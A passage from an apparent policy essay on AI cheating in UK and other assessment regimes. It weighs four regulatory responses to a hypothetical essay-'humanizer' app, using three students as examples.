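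In England, the exams regulator Ofqual also concentrates on assessment and students. In April, Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advised exam boards on the "reasonable steps" they should take against AI cheating under existing rules. In November, its head, Sir Ian Bauckham, warned that students who hid their use of AI in coursework could lose an entire GCSE or A-level, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026). There is also a new certificate for universities that want to advertise their standards. Times Higher Education's *New ‘trust mark’ promises to certify ‘personally earned’ degrees* (2026) reports a former Australian chief scientist's claim that the certificate guarantees human performance.

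### One humanizer under all four approaches

Suppose a start-up outside Britain, Ireland and Australia sells a humanizer for US$15 a month through a major app store. The start-up calls it a writing assistant in the listing but promises in TikTok adverts that no detector will catch the user. Three students in the same course subscribe. Anna uses it to disguise an essay that a chatbot wrote. Bao wrote his own essay in his second language and fears a false accusation. Carla has dyslexia, and her university allows her to use software that rewords her sentences.

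A ban based on marketing would give investigators a good case, because the TikTok adverts contradict the harmless description in the store. Investigators might be unable to collect a fine from a foreign start-up, but a warning could persuade it to change the adverts. Anna, Bao and Carla would all keep their software, although fewer students like Anna would learn about it from TikTok.

The safe harbour would not cover the start-up, but it could help a regulator find the start-up's model supplier. The regulator would run a distinctive passage through the app, and whichever supplier received it would close the start-up's account. The start-up could then switch to an open-weight model, since rewording an essay is fairly easy. The chatbot that wrote Anna's essay might have watermarked it, but the humanizer would probably remove the watermark. Her submission might also differ too much from the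 chatbot company's stored answer to reveal a match.

The app store could act faster than a court. It could remove the app within a day of receiving the adverts, and cut off new downloads and payments made through the store. However, Bao and Carla would eventually lose the app too, and Anna could ask a chatbot to reword her next essay. The start-up might return under another name or sell through its own website. Asking the start-up to withdraw the adverts first would be fairer to Bao and Carla, but would give it time to prepare a replacement.

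With secure assessment, the university could let the humanizer stay on sale and ask each student to discuss their essay with a lecturer for ten minutes. Anna would have to explain an argument she did not write. She could memorise the essay, so the lecturer would need to ask about her choices as well as the text. Bao could show that he understood his own work, and would have no reason to buy a humanizer if the university ignored detector scores. Carla could receive the questions in writing or have extra time. For a course of 300 students, the conversations would take 50 hours of staff time each time the course ran.
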